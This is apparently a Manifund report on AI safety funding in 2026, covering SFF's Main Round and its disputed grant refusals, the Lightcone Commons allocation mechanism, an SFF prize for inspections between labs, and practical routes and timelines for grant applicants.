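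Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees can therefore criticise any large AI company without worrying that Astralis will lose a donor who works there. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares.

Astralis will forgo much more money by staying independent in 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. It hopes to make $100 million in grants that year while turning away what may be the largest group of new donors the field has ever had. It can do this because it already has more than a dozen other donors, but few young organisations are in that position.

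A group that refuses Anthropic's money may still receive part of the profits through a funder such as Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that invested in Anthropic's early funding rounds. A group that assesses AI companies could protect itself better by asking each funder how much of its money is in those companies' shares, limiting how much of its budget comes from any one funder, and taking several years' funding upfront in cash. A donor who has already sold the shares and paid can't withdraw the money after an unwelcome report, and a fall in the share price no longer affects the grant.

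## Shared grant rounds in 2026

A research group depends less on any one donor when several donors consider its application together. Two systems for sharing applications account for about $109 million of the giving Manifund expects in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brought Dustin Moskovitz into its main round, which Jaan Tallinn had funded alone the year before. Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's method, opened a new platform, Lightcone Commons, to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

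### SFF's largest round

SFF announced the results of its 2026 Main Round on 30 September. Its twelve evaluators recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million (after corrections), compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. SFF expects to distribute slightly more, $63.64 million, probably because some Speculation Grants were larger than the final recommendations, as happened in 2025.

According to the grant list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page, Tallinn is giving $25.1 million outright and up to $9.0 million in matching pledges. Moskovitz is giving $29.0 million, with no matching pledges. They jointly fund 70 of the grants, and Tallinn funds the other 45 alone.

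Tallinn's total is almost the same as in 2025, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the whole increase since then. Tallinn's share alone exceeded the top of the estimated range, so Moskovitz's money doesn't explain why the estimate was so low. SFF's estimates have usually been cautious. None of the ten main rounds from 2019 to 2024 fell below its estimate, and in the first round of 2023 SFF distributed $21 million after predicting $10 million.

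The largest award, $3.68 million, is for Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. Moskovitz is paying $3.01 million of it, although Good Ventures stopped supporting the organisation in 2024. METR could receive $2.20 million from Tallinn, but about two-thirds of that is a matching pledge. The round also supports work outside AI safety, including $1.36 million for a foundation that studies ageing and $673,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Manifund's comparison of funders counts the whole round as AI safety, so it slightly overstates SFF's giving to the field.

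In the first half of October, SFF reduced the recommended total from $64.58 million and warned that some details could change. In mid-November, the grants on its home page still added up to the lower figure.

In 2026, SFF also ran three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It expected to give $2–4 million in each and announce the results in November, but its home page showed no results by the middle of that month.

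### Why the Freedom Track was the largest

SFF had expected the Main Track to direct most of the money because that track was meant to support many values, including fairness and freedom, after which the other two tracks were named. Manifund reports a very different outcome. The table also includes SFF's simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

| Track | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
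|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Main | 6 | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | — | — | $10.40M |

The estimates did not limit what each track could spend. In the S-process, donors decide how much to trust each evaluator. The Freedom Track received half the money only because the donors kept preferring its evaluators as the sums grew. Its three evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million in the Main Track and $2.7 million in the Fairness Track.

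The totals don't show what the donors liked about the Freedom evaluators. The donors may have shared these evaluators' views or found their arguments better. The hours evaluators worked may also have mattered, since one 2026 evaluator believed that people who put in more hours tended to end up with larger budgets (*SFF is very suboptimal*). The grants list shows what each donor gave but not which track directed it, so outsiders can't tell whether Moskovitz relied on the Freedom evaluators more than Tallinn did.

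The result should not have surprised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), since the Freedom Track had also far exceeded its estimate in 2025. The track's name is a poor guide to what it supports, because SFF had every eligible application evaluated in all three tracks and the Freedom evaluators could fund any of them.

### The grants that SFC refused to make

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, declined to make some grants that evaluators had recommended. The evaluators had understood that they would compete to convince the donors, who would then decide.

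While the evaluators were working, SFC tried to introduce new rules on applicant eligibility. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, some of these rules were meant to prevent a large share of the money from going to "advocacy" projects. The author found the rules confusing and objected that they wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and might exclude good projects. A second evaluator agreed with the essay but did not describe their main concern, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

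SFC also asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. This panel could only advise, and SFC decided which grants to refuse. SFC had first told evaluators and Speculators that the panel would vote and could veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a mistake caused by confusion inside SFC, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

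Ashkie published his account on 9 September. As Manifund quotes it, the process led to "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions", and SFC did not make some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

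The evaluator and SFC agree that SFC intervened and that the process was confusing, but they differ over what the policy was for. The evaluator describes a limit on advocacy in general, while SFC describes a narrower concern about violence and inflammatory work. The final list includes $1.50 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, so SFC did not exclude all advocacy. To judge whether SFC treated the unsuccessful applicants fairly, outsiders would also need to know which recommendations it refused, how much money they involved and what harm it expected.

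The donors separately decided not to pay the rest of an award to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had already received a Speculation Grant. SFF announced this on 3 October, three days after announcing the results, saying it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". His removal presumably accounts for part of the $1.45 million fall in the round's total. It also shows that grantees cannot safely spend money based only on an SFF announcement.

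### Who makes the final decision?

The evaluators' recommendations are not binding. Donors own the money and can refuse a grant, as they did with Wentworth. SFC can refuse to handle a grant that a donor wants to make, but the donor can still send the money another way.

SFC argues that it is responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to make. This argument has some merit because, under the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a project that the others consider dangerous. Somebody should be able to stop such a grant, and the donors may not have time to examine all 115.

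But SFC used this power badly in 2026. It changed the rules after evaluators had started work and told them incorrectly who would decide. SFC could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing its grounds for refusal before applications opened. It could also publish the number and value of the grants it refuses, without naming the applicants.

The advisers had conflicts of interest too. Three of the four organisations that agreed to be named are grantees in the same round: the Foundation for American Innovation ($1.04 million), FAR.AI ($875,000) and the Center for AI Safety ($492,000). SFC especially valued opinions from groups that work in the same area as the proposed grant, since they know it best, but such groups may also compete with the applicant for money and influence. SFC shows individual responses only to its staff and the donors, and five panel members remain anonymous, so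 applicants can't know whether a rival advised against them.

SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing disorder. It should define the limits of its power to refuse grants before the next round.

### How Lightcone Commons works

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) keeps SFF's basic method but is meant to be faster and take less work. Each evaluator ranks the projects in the order they would fund them, and each donor ranks evaluators, projects or both. When two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose the first has $6 million and would give up to $100,000, while the second has $2 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

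As at SFF, participants could gain by hiding what they like, but Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both systems, thinks that others would notice.

| | SFF's Main Round | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Usually requires a Speculation Grant, though evaluators can admit others | Any application, or an evaluator's own suggestion |
| Reading | Evaluators skim about 200 applications and form opinions on at least 50 | Evaluators choose what to read |
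| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Matching pledges | Give applicants a boost in the calculation | Count as ordinary evidence |
| Frequency | One round a year | Every three months at launch, with monthly rounds planned |

Applicants answer three broad questions, give some practical details, and can edit their answers after submitting. Habryka imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some people could enter without writing a new proposal. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied.

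The lighter rules address a problem at SFF, where Mowshowitz found that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications at once. They also give more influence to Lightcone's staff, who read each application first and rate it from one to five stars. Evaluators might never open an application that the staff rated poorly, whereas at SFF at least one evaluator investigates every application. One reader of the launch post asked how far the staff's criteria would determine where the money went, which is a fair question because the system is presented as neutral.

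Projects that can't wait for a round may get money from direct grantors, people who have a budget from a donor and can approve grants alone. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $30,000, $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $20,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller unless the donor adds more. Direct grants resemble SFF's Speculation Grants, but applicants don't need one to be considered in the round. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to receive some money within two weeks.

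On top of each grant, donors pay a 5% fee, with 3% of the grant amount going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. Large donors pay a lower rate. At the full rate, fifteen evaluators would share $900,000 from $45 million in grants, an average of $60,000 each. The fee pays for work that SFF's evaluators have often had too little time to do. But evaluators earn nothing when they advise a donor to wait, so they have a financial reason to recommend spending now.

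Habryka first planned a round every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline. He hoped to begin monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Monthly rounds could be hard on the evaluators. He estimated that each would need 40–50 hours to get started, then at least 20–30 hours a round. At that rate, an evaluator would spend at least 240–360 hours a year on monthly rounds, compared with 80–120 on quarterly ones. Each monthly round should have fewer new applications, but the hours per round may not fall by two-thirds, as they would have to for the yearly total to stay the same.

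Lightcone promises not to block any recommendation, and donors can't block one another's grants. Like SFC, Habryka keeps the right to refuse to send a particular grant through his own organisations. But Lightcone's rules, unlike SFC's, expressly let donors use the shared process and then pay the recipient themselves. A project that SFC refuses to support could therefore still receive Tallinn's or Moskovitz's money through Lightcone.

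### The first Lightcone round

Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other donors gave $10 million. At the launch in July, Habryka's tentative list of the others was:

- Moskovitz, about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well.
- Two anonymous donors, at least $3 million and $2 million.
- The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, about $2 million each.
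- Timothy Telleen-Lawton, about $200,000, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, about $100,000.

These sums add up to about $14.3 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. A conditional offer encourages other donors to join, but it also makes the round more fragile. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, Tallinn could have withdrawn too, which would have shrunk the round from about $24.3 million to $9.3 million.

By 1 November, Lightcone expected to grant about $45 million, roughly $21 million more than the total listed at launch, so the condition had almost certainly been met. However, Manifund found that the website no longer mentioned the anonymous donors or explained the increase.

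Results were due around 23 October, but by 1 November Lightcone had not published a list of grantees or a final total. It had probably told at least some applicants their results, since the forecasting site Manifold Markets announced that the donors had decided to give it $275,000. The second round was due to close in mid-December.

Donors promise to pay within two months of confirming their final choices. If a donor doesn't pay in time, Lightcone bars that donor and tries to find replacement funding for the affected projects, but it does not guarantee the money.

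### The same donors and familiar judges

Tallinn and Moskovitz supply all the money in SFF's Main Round and made up about 62% of Lightcone's launch list. An applicant rejected by one system can try the other, but will often be asking the same two people for money. *SFF is very suboptimal* expresses the hope that SFF's donors would move to Lightcone if it proved better. That would make grantmaking more efficient, but applicants would have one fewer place to find a supporter.

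Lightcone's evaluators include people who lead organisations that seek grants from the same donors. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yafah Edelman is chief strategy officer of Epoch AI, which SFF recommended for $646,000 in 2026. Caleb Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one of the donors in the round. Habryka runs the platform, chooses most of the evaluators and is one himself. His own organisation also depends on donations.

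SFF has barred evaluators from funding applicants with whom they had serious conflicts. Lightcone relies more on openness, since by default donors and evaluators can see every evaluator's ranking. A donor could notice that an evaluator put their own employer near the top and give that evaluator less money to direct, but this works only if donors check for such conflicts. Habryka suggests that donors who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading or watching the discussions, which is not much time to learn who has worked with whom in a small field.

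Overlapping donors also complicate matching pledges. If Moskovitz's gift through one system counts as the outside money that triggers Tallinn's pledge in another, the grantee can collect the match without finding a new donor. A commenter raised this problem at Lightcone's launch. Habryka expects few applicants to ask for matching pledges through Lightcone, but SFF still uses them.

### A prize for inspections

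SFF is offering a prize for inspections between rival AI labs. It pays only for results, so it doesn't have to predict who will win. Labs would help inspect one another under independent supervision, mainly to find security risks before a model is released, such as leaks from a lab or a model escaping the closed system where its developers test it.

Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million, so the prize reaches its $20 million maximum only if others contribute $10 million. If they give $4 million, Tallinn adds $2 million and the prize is worth $11 million.

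The prize has no deadline or formal application. People can ask in advance whether their plan would qualify, which is useful because a winner has to do expensive work before receiving any money. SFF will also consider ordinary grants to help groups prepare inspections, which could allow those without savings to take part.

Prizes can also reward work that people completed before they knew about the money. The Corrigibility Research Fund, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. By the end of September 2026 it had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in ordinary grants. Such prizes are easy to judge because the results already exist, but they can't pay anyone's salary during the research.

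SFF's $20 million prize is very small for companies that raise tens of billions, so it is unlikely to persuade a lab to let competitors examine its security if the lab sees that as a serious commercial risk. It could do more for an independent group that needs money to negotiate an agreement and organise the first inspection. Because the prize is for initiating inspections, its rules will also have to distinguish a serious inspection from a superficial one arranged to win the prize.

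## Applying for a grant at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, someone who needs less than $200,000 for AI safety work can apply to several funders at any time, and a founder who needs millions can apply to Project Tailwind, a call from Coefficient Giving. A university group with an ordinary research proposal has few places to apply, because the calls written for such groups have closed.

The table lists the main open routes, along with a Foresight Institute call that closed on 31 October. The last column gives the date of the latest information, which comes from BlueDot's own pages for its four programmes and mostly from Manifund's survey of funders' websites for the others. Funders change limits and close forms at short notice, so applicants should check the funder's page before they start writing.

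| Route | Who may apply | Grant size | Form | Deadline | Stated decision time | Closed round after the form? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | People with a project, event or idea to test | Up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | None | About 5 days | No | 24 Nov |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | People moving into the field full-time | $20,000–200,000 | 45 minutes | None | About 2 weeks | No, but some interviews | 18 Nov |
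| BlueDot Seed Grants | New projects and organisations | $20,000–200,000 | 45 minutes | None | About 4 weeks | No | 23 Nov |
| BlueDot Media Grants | Journalists, writers and creators | $20,000–200,000 | Online form | None | About 4 weeks | No | 23 Nov |
| Manifund | Anyone with a charitable project | Up to $500,000 | Public proposal | None | Days | No | 1 Nov |
| Falcon Fund | Projects posted on Manifund | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | Public proposal | None | One week | No | 1 Nov |
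| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organisations, new projects | $10,000–150,000, rarely over $300,000 | Online form | None | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | No | 1 Nov |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage nonprofits | Not published | 1–3 pages and a CV | None | First reply within 21 days | No, but a call for some | 1 Nov |
| ILIAD | Researchers in foundational alignment | Not published | Open call | None | Not published | Not stated | 1 Nov |
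| SFF Speculation Grants | Projects seeking SFF money | No set size | One form for the grant and the next round | None | None promised | Yes, SFF's next round | 1 Nov |
| Lightcone Commons | Any project | No set size | Three broad questions | Second round closes mid-December | Two months at launch | Yes, the next shared round | 1 Nov |
| Coefficient capacity-building call | Individuals and organisations | No set size | Online form | None | Most within 3 months | No | 1 Nov |
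| Project Tailwind | Founders | $200,000 to over $200 million | Expression of interest | None, but may close early | None promised | Yes, invited proposal and pitch | 1 Nov |
| Foresight AI Nodes | Preferably members of its hubs | Usually $30,000–100,000 | Closed | 31 October | About 3 months | — | 1 Nov |

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports work that brings people into the field or helps those already in it. Part-time projects qualify, and applicants can ask for a faster decision. UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI* puts the average grant at around $300,000. According to CSDE's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Coefficient has a second rolling call for courses, fellowships, conferences and similar programmes on a wider range of subjects, including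 biosecurity and forecasting.

Two other open grant programs suit fewer applicants. Mercor's fund takes rolling applications, but only for work at institutions in the US or UK. The Future of Life Institute funds people who make digital content about AI risk. It publishes no grant sizes and warns that reviews are taking longer than usual.

### Funders without an open form

Several large funders have no form for AI safety research:

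- **No public route:** the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has none either, and on 1 November its new website was only a placeholder.
- **Email only:** Macroscopic, which leaves most proposals unanswered, and Halcyon Futures. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests but lets people email ideas.
- **Between calls:** Schmidt Sciences and grantmaking.ai, which has announced no second round.
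- **Nearly finished:** the industry-backed fund described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has distributed two rounds of grants.

Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences to give about $710 million in 2026, or 38% of the total it forecasts. Much less than the other 62% is available through application forms, because Coefficient also finds most of its grantees itself. Introductions and published work are therefore worth some time for anyone who needs a large sum, even while an application is pending.

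### BlueDot Impact's grants

BlueDot Impact at first gave rapid grants only to people taking or teaching its courses, and it reimbursed project expenses but typically didn't pay people for their time, according to its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. After giving away its first $50,000, BlueDot raised the limit on a grant to $10,000 and began to support events and other work, according to its *We’ve given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*. The limit is now $20,000, and the money can cover living costs, computing, travel and venues.

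BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that people in BlueDot's courses, or active in the AI safety or biosecurity community, are more likely to succeed, though others can still apply. Successful applicants submit a claim and, after BlueDot completes its checks, receive a single payment, which transfer fees may reduce. They need written approval for any major change of plan and must send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

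Career Transition Grants pay for a fixed period of full-time work. They come with more supervision than most small grants, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Grantees can't keep even a part-time job, and they send BlueDot weekly updates on what they have produced and learned. They also regularly discuss whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Anyone who finds a full-time job during the grant returns the unspent money.

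BlueDot wants evidence that an applicant is already moving towards the field, such as research, writing or strong work in another subject. It also wants a serious idea of how the person could contribute and a way to test it, but it doesn't expect a settled career plan. Staff may review a work sample, contact a reference or ask an outside expert, and they interview some applicants. They generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, because they think most people have a more direct way into the field.

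In September these grants replaced Coefficient Giving's own career programme, for which Coefficient aimed to answer applicants within six weeks. The two organisations evaluated applications jointly for some weeks from May, as Coefficient announced at the time.

BlueDot's Seed Grants pay for the first 6–12 months of a new project or organisation, and sometimes go to companies. Its Media Grants are newer. BlueDot also runs Incubator Week, which brings would-be founders to San Francisco for five days at BlueDot's expense. Founders can receive up to $200,000 if BlueDot backs their pitch. The latest cohort met in mid-November.

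By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,181 Rapid Grants worth $3,498,551, a mean of about $3,000, and 95 Career Transition Grants worth $5,651,415, a mean of about $59,000. Recent Rapid Grants have been larger on average. The 104 that BlueDot added between 15 October and 1 November totalled $468,000, a mean of $4,500. BlueDot made another 181 Rapid Grants in the next 23 days, almost eight a day.

BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, dated 23 November, gives later totals for the other programmes. The 19 Seed Grants averaged about $79,000 and the 11 Media Grants about $73,000. The page lists 84 Career Transition Grants, 11 fewer than three weeks earlier. BlueDot may have moved 11 of them into its new media category, but that alone wouldn't explain the new career total of $5.3 million, since subtracting the $803,000 in media grants from the earlier total leaves about $4.8 million.

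BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia, which rules out many capable applicants.

### The GTR fund, the Falcon Fund, ILIAD and Foresight

The GTR AI Safety Fund opened on 14 September 2026. It belongs to a Berlin nonprofit that the investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded in 2023. The nonprofit had already given early support to Apollo Research, Safe AI Forum and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, among others. GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026) says support can range from a first payment for research or computing to several years' help building an organisation. GTR also offers advice and introductions.

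GTR accepts applicants at any career stage from any country. Its subjects include loss of control, cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, concentration of power, and ways to verify international agreements. People can also nominate someone else by email, which helps talented researchers who wouldn't think of applying. The foundation can support only nonprofit projects, but Beckers's family office can invest in companies that reduce risk substantially.

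An applicant can't tell from GTR's website how much to request. A budget of €50 million spread over three to seven years is about €7–17 million a year, enough for 70–170 grants of €100,000 each year. The foundation lists only four people, two of them the Beckers siblings, so a large number of applications could soon slow it down.

The Falcon Fund is much smaller. Its leader, the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, renewed its call for proposals on 29 September with $500,000 to give. By then the fund had made five grants totalling $140,000, an average of $28,000. On 1 November its page listed 17 proposals. Proposals are public, which may not suit an applicant whose employer doesn't know they plan to leave.

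ILIAD supports mathematical and other foundational work on alignment, including work by people outside universities. It may offer research advice, collaborators or administrative support instead of money. Its funding page now lists one general call, and no longer includes an earlier call for theory of a common type of neural network.

The Foresight Institute funds people who work at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and has recently added a site in Cape Town. Its 2026 call covered local computing power, AI-led science, and ways for AI systems to coordinate with people and each other. In *II. Coordination and accountability*, the institute asks for methods that don't give all the power to one model, company or government. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists similar interests for an earlier programme, including tools to detect collusion between AI systems, so another call on these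 subjects is plausible. Grantees must release their work as open source, which excludes some security research. Applicants to the latest call should hear by about the end of January 2027.

### Promised waits and actual waits

BlueDot reports that its past decisions took an average of 5 days for Rapid Grants and, as of the start of November, 12 days for Career Transition Grants. These are the best figures available for any open route. But some decisions may take much longer than the average, and payment checks come after the decision, so a month is a safer allowance for someone who needs the money for rent.

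Most other funders publish only target waiting times. The Transformative AI Fund says applicants will wait 6–8 weeks, but its application form warns that it may take longer. When the fund launched, EA Funds said it would not give figures until it was confident in them. The long waits at the fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, are another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

Shared rounds have fixed dates, which makes their delays easier to measure. SFF published its 2026 Main Round recommendations 161 days after the deadline. Lightcone Commons aimed to finish its first round in two months, and had told at least one applicant the result by 1 November, ten weeks after the deadline. Its second round closes in mid-December, but Lightcone lists a cutoff three weeks earlier, so people who apply in December will probably have to wait for the third round.

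Coefficient expects to decide most capacity-building applications within three months. It awarded grants to Jacob Tsimerman's institute and Resolution much faster, but both went to people with exceptional reputations, so their timing is a poor guide for other applicants. Coefficient doesn't say how long Project Tailwind applicants may wait for a pitch meeting.

### Why acceptance rates don't carry over

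In its 2026 round, grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Screeners removed 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, a success rate below 8%. It took applications for its second round through Lightcone Commons until 31 October.

The funding rate at grantmaking.ai depended heavily on its budget of $1 million. Its grants averaged $30,303, and funding all 91 endorsed projects at that average would have cost about $2.8 million and raised the rate to 16%. Other funders can adjust their budgets to the proposals they receive. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $5 million on a recent call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, but raised that to about $13 million because it received many good applications.

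Published rates also measure different things. Coefficient's careers call drew 474 applications, and the published 23% is the share that reached a second stage (111), not the share that received grants. SFF says that over 95% of the applications its evaluators assessed in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, which is the usual way to reach the evaluators. That figure is therefore not an applicant's chance of getting a Speculation Grant. BlueDot's grant pages give the number of awards but not the number of applications, so its success rate is unknown.

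Funds also attract different applicants. A fund with a short application form open to everyone attracts people with half-formed ideas, while a fund for research on a single technical problem mostly attracts people who have thought about that problem. A strong applicant may have a much better chance than the average applicant at either fund.

Applying to several funders raises the chance of getting a grant, but by less than it would if the funders decided independently. Reviewers tend to notice the same weaknesses, and some people judge for more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, for example, runs the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. If three funders each accept 10% of applicants, the chance of at least one grant is somewhere between 10% and 27%, where 27% is the chance if their decisions are independent (1 − 0.9³).

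### A graduate who needs $30,000 for six months

For a recent graduate who wants to try alignment research and needs $5,000 a month to live on, BlueDot's Career Transition Grant is the best grant to apply for first, because the sum is within its range and the answer should come in about two weeks. The graduate should attach something concrete, such as a small experiment or a careful attempt to reproduce a published result.

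The Falcon Fund is worth trying in the same week if the graduate doesn't mind a public proposal. The amount requested is close to the fund's average grant, and Lightcone Commons can import the proposal later. If both refuse, the graduate can apply to the Transformative AI Fund and GTR together, since neither has a deadline and GTR should first reply well before the other fund decides.

With BlueDot's support, the money could arrive in about a month. If the graduate has to wait for the Transformative AI Fund, three months is a safer assumption, and resigning from a job before then would be unwise.

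A Rapid Grant is the obvious fallback. The maximum of $20,000 would pay for four months, but most grants are far smaller, so the graduate should expect enough for computing costs or about a month's work. The graduate could still use that to produce the work sample a second application needs. The Deep Field Fellowship, an eight-week course in San Francisco starting on 1 February 2027, is another possibility. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* says that BlueDot covers flights, housing and food.

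This order changes for some people. A graduate living in India can't receive money from BlueDot and should start with GTR, which has no geographic focus. Someone who wants the $30,000 for a master's degree will probably need a university scholarship.

A grant can also fall short after tax. BlueDot describes its career grant as a fellowship with no employment relationship and tells grantees to get their own tax advice. A graduate who owes 20% tax on the grant would need $37,500 to have $30,000 left.

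### A university group that needs $800,000

Suppose a professor wants to hire two postdoctoral researchers and rent computing power for two years. The professor is too late for the technical calls that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025 or earlier in 2026. Abstracts for the US government's AI Forge programme were due on 6 November.

SFF is the best open route. Its 2026 grants averaged about $549,000, so a request for $800,000 would be large but not unusual for a successful group. A single Speculator has only $400,000–500,000 to give and is unlikely to spend it all on one project. The group should therefore explain what a small first grant would achieve, since even $20,000 would guarantee consideration in the next round. If SFF keeps to its 2026 timetable, it will close that round in April 2027 and announce results in September, about nine months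 after a December application.

The group should also apply to Lightcone Commons, whose next round could finish sooner, and ask GTR whether it would consider a university project of this size. ILIAD is worth applying to if the work is theoretical. None of these is designed for university research, so the professor should have the full proposal ready in case Schmidt Sciences or the UK institute opens a new call.

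Splitting the project between funders may help. Coefficient's capacity-building call is unlikely to fund a laboratory's general research but may pay for training that the laboratory hosts. If $250,000 of the budget would bring visiting students into the field, the group could apply to Coefficient for that part and expect an answer within about three months. The remaining $550,000 would be almost exactly the average SFF grant.

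As a fallback, $150,000 from the Transformative AI Fund could pay for one researcher and a first set of results.

The university's own procedures add time. For another Coefficient call, University at Albany's *Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* told researchers that Albany's foundation office managed the first letter. Researchers also had to check that they were eligible to lead a grant, since junior staff may not be. The professor should contact their university's foundation office before a call opens, because some calls last only eight weeks.

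### A founder who needs $5 million

A founder who wants $5 million to build, for example, an organisation that audits AI companies should apply to Project Tailwind first. The request falls in its seed range. A sensible order would be:

1. **Talk to existing groups.** Coefficient recommends this, and the conversations also produce people who can vouch for the founder.
2. **Choose the stage.** An experienced founder with a team and a tested plan can ask for $5 million immediately. Others should request pre-seed money, perhaps $1 million for nine months, and ask for the rest when the idea works.
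3. **Submit the form early.** Coefficient may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. Because of its filter for AI-written text, the founder should write the proposal personally.
4. **Approach others at the same time.** Halcyon could provide up to $3 million, and SFF and Lightcone could each supply part of the budget.

A founder with a strong reputation might have an answer within two months. One who starts with pre-seed money can expect to wait at least six to nine months for the full $5 million, allowing about three months for each decision and some time between them to test the idea. Some applicants may get no reply. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones.

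Coefficient also recruits founders directly. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes hiring recruiters to look for them and reshaping a planned organisation around the founder's strengths. A founder may therefore have a better chance of funding by asking what Coefficient wants built than by defending a fixed plan. This suits someone committed to one idea poorly, because the organisation Coefficient funds could differ from the one they wanted to start.

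If Coefficient Giving declines, a BlueDot Seed Grant of up to $200,000 could pay for a small first version. Six months of results and BlueDot's introductions to larger funders would strengthen a second application. If the founder could earn revenue, Coefficient can also, with permission, refer promising companies to investors who care about safety. It warns that funding a company takes longer than funding a nonprofit.

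### Legal status and fiscal sponsors

The graduate can receive money as an individual, and the professor's grant would go to the university. The founder will need a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor to receive Project Tailwind's seed money, but not its pre-seed money.

A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives a grant on behalf of a project. It holds the money, makes sure the project spends it on charitable work, and often employs the staff. Founders can therefore start before a new charity gains tax-exempt status. The sponsor usually charges a fee and has final legal control over the money. If it charges 7%, a $5 million grant leaves $4.65 million for the project. Founders should agree in writing with the sponsor on how the project and its remaining money can later move to a new charity.

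A project that could be either a charity or a company should decide which to be before it applies, because GTR and Coefficient both restrict their support for companies. Individuals and groups outside the United States can wait longer for Coefficient's money and may face extra requirements.

### Overhead limits

Universities charge grants for buildings, administration and other shared costs, often at rates well above what these funders allow. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs (the costs of the project itself). Coefficient Giving typically allows other organisations 15%. Foresight's limit is 10%. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* sets a limit of 10% of direct costs.

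The budget depends on whether overheads are limited to a percentage of direct costs or of the whole award. With a limit of 10% of direct costs, the professor's $800,000 would contain $727,273 for research and $72,727 for overheads. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 multi-agent call allowed 10% of the whole award, so the same sum could contain $720,000 for research and $80,000 for overheads. If the university normally charges 50% of direct costs, it would charge $363,636 on a research budget of $727,273, so under the first limit it would have to accept $290,909 less than usual. The professor needs the university to agree to this before applying, since Coefficient doesn't negotiate its limit for universities.

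If a university passes part of a grant to a partner, Coefficient lets it charge overheads only on the part it keeps. On a research budget of $700,000 with $200,000 for a partner, the university could charge at most $50,000 in overheads, which is 10% of the remaining $500,000.

### Telling funders about other applications

Applicants should list their other applications, with the amounts and the dates on which they expect answers. Funders in this field talk to each other, Manifund's offers are public, and Lightcone imports proposals from other platforms, so a funder may find out about a pending request that an applicant hid and think the applicant dishonest. Listing applications also prevents two funders from paying for the same six months of work.

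It can cause delays, however. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier fast-grant programme, describes "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a project first. Applicants can make this less likely by stating what they would do with part of the money, so that a funder can decide without waiting for anyone else. The professor could say that $400,000 would pay for one researcher for two years, and that a second grant would pay for another researcher.

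A grantee who receives a second grant should tell both funders before spending it. A funder that learns of an overlap early may agree to extend the work instead of asking for money back.

### Planning for renewal

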